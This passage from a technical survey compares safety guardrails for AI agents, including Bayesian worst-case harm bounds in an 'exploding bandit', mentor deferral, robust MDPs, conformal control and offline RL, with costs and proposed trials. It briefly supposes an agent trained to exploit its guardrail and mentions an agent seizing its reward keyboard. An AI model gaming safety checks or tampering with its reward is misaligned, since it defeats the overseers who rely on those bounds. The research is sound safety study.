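Other remedies change the update rule. *From robust tests to Bayes-like posterior distributions* (2021) constructs a substitute for the posterior that stays concentrated near the truth when the data come from slightly outside the model. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) replaces the logarithmic loss with one that has an adjustable exponent, and bounds how much a small change in the likelihood can affect prediction quality. When the predicted densities are at most 1, the bound's main constant is about 3.3 for an exponent of 1.5 and about 102 for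 1.01. It becomes infinite at 1, where the method is ordinary Bayesian updating.

The theorems show that designers can't derive a safety bound from closeness in total variation alone. This matters for an agent with a camera, because any particular image has an extremely small probability under every hypothesis. The theorems don't show that Bayesian agents usually fail, since real modeling errors are not designed to be as harmful as possible.

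### Which approaches avoid these failures

| Approach | Wrong weights | Missed hypothesis | Truth outside the class | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over plausible hypotheses | Correctable if κ is known | Can void the bound | Can void the bound | Larger sets and more false alarms |
| Rectangular ambiguity sets built from counts | Avoided | Avoided | Safe if the sets contain the real transition probabilities | Values that are too low, and large amounts of data |
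| Infra-Bayesian partial hypotheses | No exact prior needed | Still possible in large classes | Safe if some partial hypothesis is true | Efficient algorithms only for narrow classes |
| Asking a mentor | Avoided for world models | Avoided for world models | Safe if the mentor's policy is in its class and safety carries over to similar inputs | Many questions |
| Conformal control | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Limits only average losses, which the agent must observe and survive |
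| Averaging over the posterior | Small total errors have small effects | Small effect | Average may be badly wrong | No useful limit on harm under a rare true hypothesis |

The worst-case rule can fail in all three ways, but its guarantee is broader when its assumptions hold, because it covers dangers that neither the designers nor the mentor has described.

### What would settle the question

A theorem could settle the matter for a useful class of hypotheses. It would need to provide an efficient algorithm whose estimate of harm is, with known probability, at least as high as the worst plausible forecast but not much higher. The hardness results make it unlikely that such an algorithm exists for every class, so the class would need structure that the algorithm could exploit. The theorem would also have to establish how far reality can depart from the class before the guarantee fails.

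An experiment could start with the ten-digit strings that Bengio and colleagues used, for which the exact posterior is easy to compute:

1. Researchers plant harmful hypotheses with known posterior weights between 0.01 and 0.00005 and count how often each approximation misses them.
2. They train an agent to earn as much as possible while passing the approximate guardrail.
3. They remove the true hypothesis from the class and repeat both tests.
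4. They use longer strings, for which nobody can compute the exact posterior but the researchers still know the truth that they planted.

In each test, researchers would compare δ with the share of episodes in which the real probability of harm ever exceeds the bound. With 10,000 episodes, they could measure a failure rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point. They should also count the most dangerous actions separately. In a test by Bengio and colleagues with the exact posterior and a large α, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem required, but it usually underestimated harm for actions with a real harm probability of 0.5.

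If the failure rate stayed below δ as the strings grew longer and the agent learned to exploit the guardrail, approximate worst-case bounds would be credible for problems of this kind. If the failure rate rose above δ only after the agent's training, the designers would know to close the estimator's loopholes before improving its average accuracy.

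## What caution costs in performance and computing time

A safety bound that still holds under approximation can be useless, because a guardrail that rejects every action satisfies any bound on harm. The drawbacks of caution include the reward the agent gives up and the computation needed to plan cautiously.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured this loss in their experiment with ten actions and a hidden string of ten binary digits. Each action has ten known binary features. An action's average reward is the number of positions where its features and the hidden string both have a 1, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible strings and updates them after each reward. It picks actions at random but favors those with a high expected reward.

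If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about 4.1, the average reward of the best of the ten actions in a typical episode. The most rewarding actions are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

A guardrail blocks every action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeds a limit C. If it blocks all ten actions, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails at several values of C, averaging over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

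| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the true string (a "cheating" ideal) | Near zero at small C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the cheating guardrail |
| Cautious hypothesis from Proposition 3.3 | Low | Low |
| Highest forecast in the plausible set, α near 0 | Low | Low |
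| Same, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Same, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |

A small α blocks almost every action at first because all strings start out equally plausible. If α is at most 1/1,024, the set at the first step contains every string, including the one with ten 1s, which predicts the highest possible reward for every action. Under that string, an action with three 1s among its features has about a 13% chance of causing an explosion, so at C = 0.1 the guardrail blocks every action with three or more 1s. In about 57% of episodes, no action is left and the episode ends before the first step. The posterior average initially blocks only actions with five or more 1s, so fewer than 1% of episodes start with no allowed action.

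The set shrinks slowly as data accumulate. To guarantee the bound in Proposition 4.5 with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If a string is wrong by 1 about the average reward of the chosen actions, its weight takes about 20 observations to fall to about 0.00005 times the true string's weight, and an episode has at most 25 steps.

With α = 0.1, the set contains at most ten strings. Their highest forecast can be above or below the posterior average, which helps explain why neither guardrail was consistently better at intermediate values of α. But 0.1 is far too high for the theorem to apply. In this experiment, the guardrail let the agent do very little at the settings that gave a useful guarantee.

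The cheating guardrail shows that C matters even when the agent knows the truth. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of dying. To keep the risk below 5% per episode, C would have to be about 0.002.

In a separate test, the agent chose actions uniformly at random, and no guardrail or explosion stopped it. The theorem guarantees that the harm estimate is high enough in at least a share 1 − 1,024α of cases, but this bound is uninformative once α exceeds about 0.001. At large α, the actual share was much higher than the bound because of less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low, because few strings predict such high rewards and a small set often contains none of them.

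All these results used the exact posterior, which the researchers could compute only because the problem is tiny. The results therefore measure the performance lost to caution, without any added loss from approximation.

### Extreme pessimism and constant deferral

In 1994 Heger defined a learning rule that maximizes the worst possible return. The rule counts every outcome that could follow an action, however improbable. If every route to work carries some tiny risk of a fatal accident, the rule rates them all equally, even if one is safer. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett tested a milder rule, which assumes that at each future step the agent takes the worst action with some fixed probability and otherwise takes the best.

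Cohen and Hutter's β-pessimistic agent takes the worst case over hypotheses, not over chance outcomes, so Gaskett's finding doesn't apply to it directly. But the agent may also become useless if β is too high. In the post introducing the agent, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, summarizing the work for the Alignment Newsletter, took this to mean that the agent might always defer to its mentor.

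Taken literally, this contradicts the theorem that the probability of deferring tends to zero for every β. However, the theorem gives no rate, and Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts acting.

How many more observations a more cautious agent needs depends on whether the data can distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose a false alarm and the truth start with equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to a coin landing heads. An agent at β = 0.95 can typically drop the false alarm after about 145 tosses, and one at β = 0.9999999 after about 790. Extreme caution then takes five or six times as much data, which may be acceptable.

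More data doesn't rule out the altered copies of the truth from the precedent theorem. If β is high enough to keep them in the set, the agent avoids causing unprecedented events, even beneficial ones. Cohen acknowledges that a safe agent might never become much better than a human. He also suspects, but has not proved, that ordinary good behavior, such as not taking control of the reward keyboard, requires a much lower β than the theorem does.

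### Offline learning with and without a penalty

Offline reinforcement learning allows a larger comparison because researchers can train cautious and averaging agents on the same data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests NEUBAY, an averaging agent, on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. NEUBAY trains 100 networks to predict the next state and reward, and treats them as draws from the posterior. It then trains a policy to do well on average across the networks. The policy has memory, so it can adapt to what it observes during a test.

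An example from the paper shows when this should help. The training data contain only pulls of an arm that pays 1 unit half the time. A second arm is untested. With a strong enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent always pulls the familiar arm, whereas an averaging agent tries the untested arm first. Suppose the averaging agent makes ten trial pulls out of 100 and then keeps to the better arm. Compared with the cautious agent, it gains about 30 units if the second arm pays 80% of the time and loses about 3 if that arm pays only 20% of the time.

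On the robot tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method that learns a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL collection | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL collection | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects with a robotic arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

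A cautious method had the highest average in every group, but NEUBAY achieved the best score so far on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The results depended on the data:

- When the data came from poor policies, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets.
- With data of medium quality that covered a moderate range of situations, it was among the best on 5 of 7.
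- With data of medium quality that covered only a narrow range, it was among the best on 3 of 15.

The paper suggests that the last result may reflect a poor approximation of the posterior. If so, the result is evidence against this way of averaging, not against averaging in general.

The researchers also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, weak penalties left the average score at about 80, while the strongest reduced it to 57. In the mazes where NEUBAY had some success, even the weakest penalty cut the average from 43 to 5. But on one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty strength differed between datasets.

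Removing the penalty worked only because NEUBAY trained on long imagined sequences, often 64 to 512 steps. When a sequence ends, the agent relies on its own estimate of later rewards, which tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. Discounting reduces the effect of this error in longer sequences. At γ = 0.99, the estimate counts for 95% of its value after five steps but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY stops a sequence early when its networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data. A stricter limit on disagreement shortened the sequences, and the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80 to 23.

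On one typical dataset, each training run took about ten hours on a single graphics processor, six for the 100 networks and four for the policy.

The comparison doesn't measure safety. A robot that falls starts again, and the scores are averages. On one walking dataset, NEUBAY scored 106 with a standard deviation of 23, while the best earlier method scored 96 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The researchers tuned NEUBAY by testing it in the real environment (here a simulation), as is common for competing methods, but this would be impossible if tests were dangerous. They suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

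### What robust planning can guarantee

Robust planning gives a guaranteed return, which designers can compare with the expected return under the average model. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) shows that the gap between these returns depends heavily on the shape of the ambiguity set. In one of its examples, an action has two good outcomes that each pay 0.25 and a bad one that pays −1. Their average probabilities under the posterior are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so the action pays about 0.19 on average.

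An ordinary L1 set also guards against harmless shifts between the two good outcomes, so Behzadian and colleagues give more weight to changes in the bad outcome's probability. Their set has about the same volume, but the expected payoff varies half as much within it. At 80% confidence, the guaranteed payoff rises from −0.06 to 0.16.

They tested this method on five standard problems with 20 observations of each state-action pair. The table below shows the returns guaranteed at 95% confidence with L1 sets. "Standard" sets use a concentration bound instead of a posterior.

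| Problem | States | Return under the average model | Standard set | Standard set, optimized weights | Posterior set | Posterior set, optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming up a river | 6 | 63,080 | 12,555 | 29,472 | 25,252 | 47,284 |
| Replacing a machine | 10 | −16.8 | −115 | −34.5 | −42.0 | −23.7 |
| Managing inventory | About 30 | 163 | −8.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Controlling a population | About 50 | −4,127 | −27,501 | −27,047 | −25,741 | −12,200 |
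| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Using the posterior improved the guarantee on every problem, and optimizing the weights improved it again. In the river problem, it rose from 20% to 75% of the return under the average model. In the inventory problem, even the best L1 set guaranteed only 9%. These are lower bounds, so the policies may earn much more in practice.

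The posterior-based figures may be too favorable because Behzadian and colleagues drew only 20 models from the posterior. Even in the smallest problem, with 12 state-action pairs, the method requires the distance within which 99.6% of draws lie, and 20 draws are too few to estimate that reliably.

Standard sets also need much more data as the number of states grows. Petrik and Russel's *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) gives their L1 budget as

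√( (2/n) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ) )

for S states, A actions and n observations of each state-action pair. With 200 states, two actions and δ = 0.05, 20 observations per pair give a budget of 3.8, which is above the maximum distance of 2 and so rules out nothing. Reducing the budget to 1 takes about 118,000 observations in total, and with 400 states it takes about 459,000. Doubling the number of states thus roughly quadruples the amount of data required.

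Caution reduced performance relatively little in Jin and Egami's application to conspiracy beliefs. Compared with treating everyone, the benefit-maximizing conformal policy reduced the estimated harm rate by 37% and gave up about 11% of the benefit. But designers won't have data from a randomized experiment for unprecedented dangers.

### How long robust planning takes

Robust planning can be much faster than general-purpose optimization software makes it seem. Specialized algorithms save time, for example, when an opponent has one L1 budget per state and must divide it among the actions. Suppose a state has two actions, both with the estimated next-state distribution from the earlier L1 example and an expected value of 7.5. Each 0.2 of budget used on an action lowers its value by 1. To find the worst case for a total budget of 0.4, the algorithm picks a target value, computes how much budget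 the opponent needs to lower each action to that value, and adds up the amounts. It repeatedly halves the range of possible targets to find the lowest one within the budget. Lowering both actions to 6 would take 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total, which is too much. Lowering them to 6.5 takes exactly 0.4, so the worst-case value is 6.5.

*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) compares such methods with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on a desktop processor. The times below are for 200 sweeps, with a separate L1 budget for each state and action and equal weights on all next states.

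| Problem | States | Gurobi (seconds) | Specialized algorithm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | 14 | 0.02 |
| Inventory | 500 | 583 | 0.36 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | Over 10,000 | 20 |
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.18 |
| Pole on a cart | 4,000 | 23 | 1.9 |

Solving time depends on the number of actions and possible next states as well as the number of states. The inventory problem with 1,000 states has up to 375 actions, and many next states can follow each one. The pole problem has only two actions and few possible next states, so it is much faster to solve even with 4,000 states. The tests used a discount factor of 0.995. At that value, 200 sweeps are not enough for an accurate solution, because they guarantee only that the error falls to 37% of its initial size. Reducing it a thousandfold could take about 1,400 sweeps, or a little over two minutes for the largest inventory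 problem. The paper describes a form of policy iteration that needs fewer sweeps.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives specialized algorithms for L1, L2 and divergence-based sets in which the opponent has one budget per state. These algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning, so computing time is a weak argument against robust planning with these sets.

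Some goals depend on whether the agent ever reaches a certain state, such as running out of stock, rather than on its total reward. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) compares a new algorithm for such goals with an older method that lists every corner of the ambiguity sets. The number of corners grows so quickly that the older method ran out of time at a few hundred states, while the new one solved inventory problems with about 1,200 states.

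Designers can also save computing time by accepting a looser bound. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) studies problems whose states consist of several variables, including one on avoiding aircraft collisions. Listing all corners of the combined set of distributions gives the exact value. Calculating with intervals is generally faster, but it includes distributions outside the original set, so the guaranteed value is lower. McCormick relaxation, an intermediate method, gave the best balance of speed and accuracy.

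These problems are still small. By comparison, *madupite* (2025), a solver for ordinary MDPs that runs on computing clusters, is designed for more than a million states. Sampling can handle even larger problems because it doesn't list the states. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* demonstrates its averaging planner on a problem with infinitely many states, though without a worst-case guarantee.

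### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost before deployment | Cost per decision | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over plausible hypotheses | Estimate of harm is high enough, with probability 1 − δ | True hypothesis is in the class and has enough prior weight | Little with an exact posterior, training with an amortized one | Search for up to 1/α hypotheses | Half a million candidate policies, with a posterior that splits into independent parts |
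| Learned models with an uncertainty penalty | Return is at least the penalized value | Penalty covers the loss from model errors | Hours of training | One network pass | Simulated robots |
| Rectangular ambiguity sets | Return is at least the calculated value, with probability 1 − δ | Sets contain the true transition probabilities | Seconds to minutes in the tests above | Table lookup | 4,000 states |
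| Infra-Bayesian partial hypotheses | Low regret against the value a true hypothesis guarantees | Some partial hypothesis is true | Little | Polynomial only for narrow classes | Two-armed bandit with traps |
| Asking a mentor | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Mentor's policy is in a simple class, and safety carries over to similar inputs | Listing the policies | Pass through the list, sometimes the mentor's time | Theorems only |
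| Conformal control | Average loss stays close to a target | Agent observes its losses, and a safe setting exists | Little | A few operations plus ordinary planning | Simulated robot among filmed pedestrians |
| Conformal treatment rule | Limited probability of treating and harming a new person | New people come from the same population | A randomized experiment | One count | 667 people |
| Averaging with tree search | Best average return, in the limit of many simulations | Accurate prior | Little | Thousands of simulations | Simulated task with infinitely many states |
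| Averaging over learned networks | None on harm | Networks represent the posterior well | About ten hours of training | One network pass | Simulated robots |
| Guardrail with a trained predictor | Limited chance that training produces a dangerous predictor | Training doesn't favor dangerous predictors | Training a large network | Two estimates | First products planned for 2027 |

### A trial that could settle the dispute

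The exploding bandit measures both reward and deaths, but it is a tiny problem. The robot benchmarks are larger but have no irreversible failures. A decisive trial would give every method the same data and computing budget on simulated tasks as large as the robot benchmarks, where one disaster permanently ends the run, and would measure both reward and deaths.

1. Researchers plant a hazard in a known share of the tasks and leave it out of the training data.
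2. They give every method that uses a prior an accurate one in half of the trials, and one that makes the hazard ten times too improbable in the rest.
3. They tune each method on separate tasks, so that no method learns about the hazard from the test.
4. They vary each method's level of caution and record its average return, its disaster rate and its computing time per decision.

The trial would need many more runs than the robot benchmarks use. NEUBAY's main D4RL scores come from six training runs with 20 test episodes each, or 120 episodes per dataset. Distinguishing a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,000 independent runs per setting.

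If averaging earned a higher return at every disaster rate, even with the inaccurate prior, there would be little reason to use a worst-case rule on such tasks. If averaging did better only with the accurate prior, the choice would depend on how far designers trust their estimates of rare dangers, and the results would show how much return they give up to protect against a mistake in those estimates.
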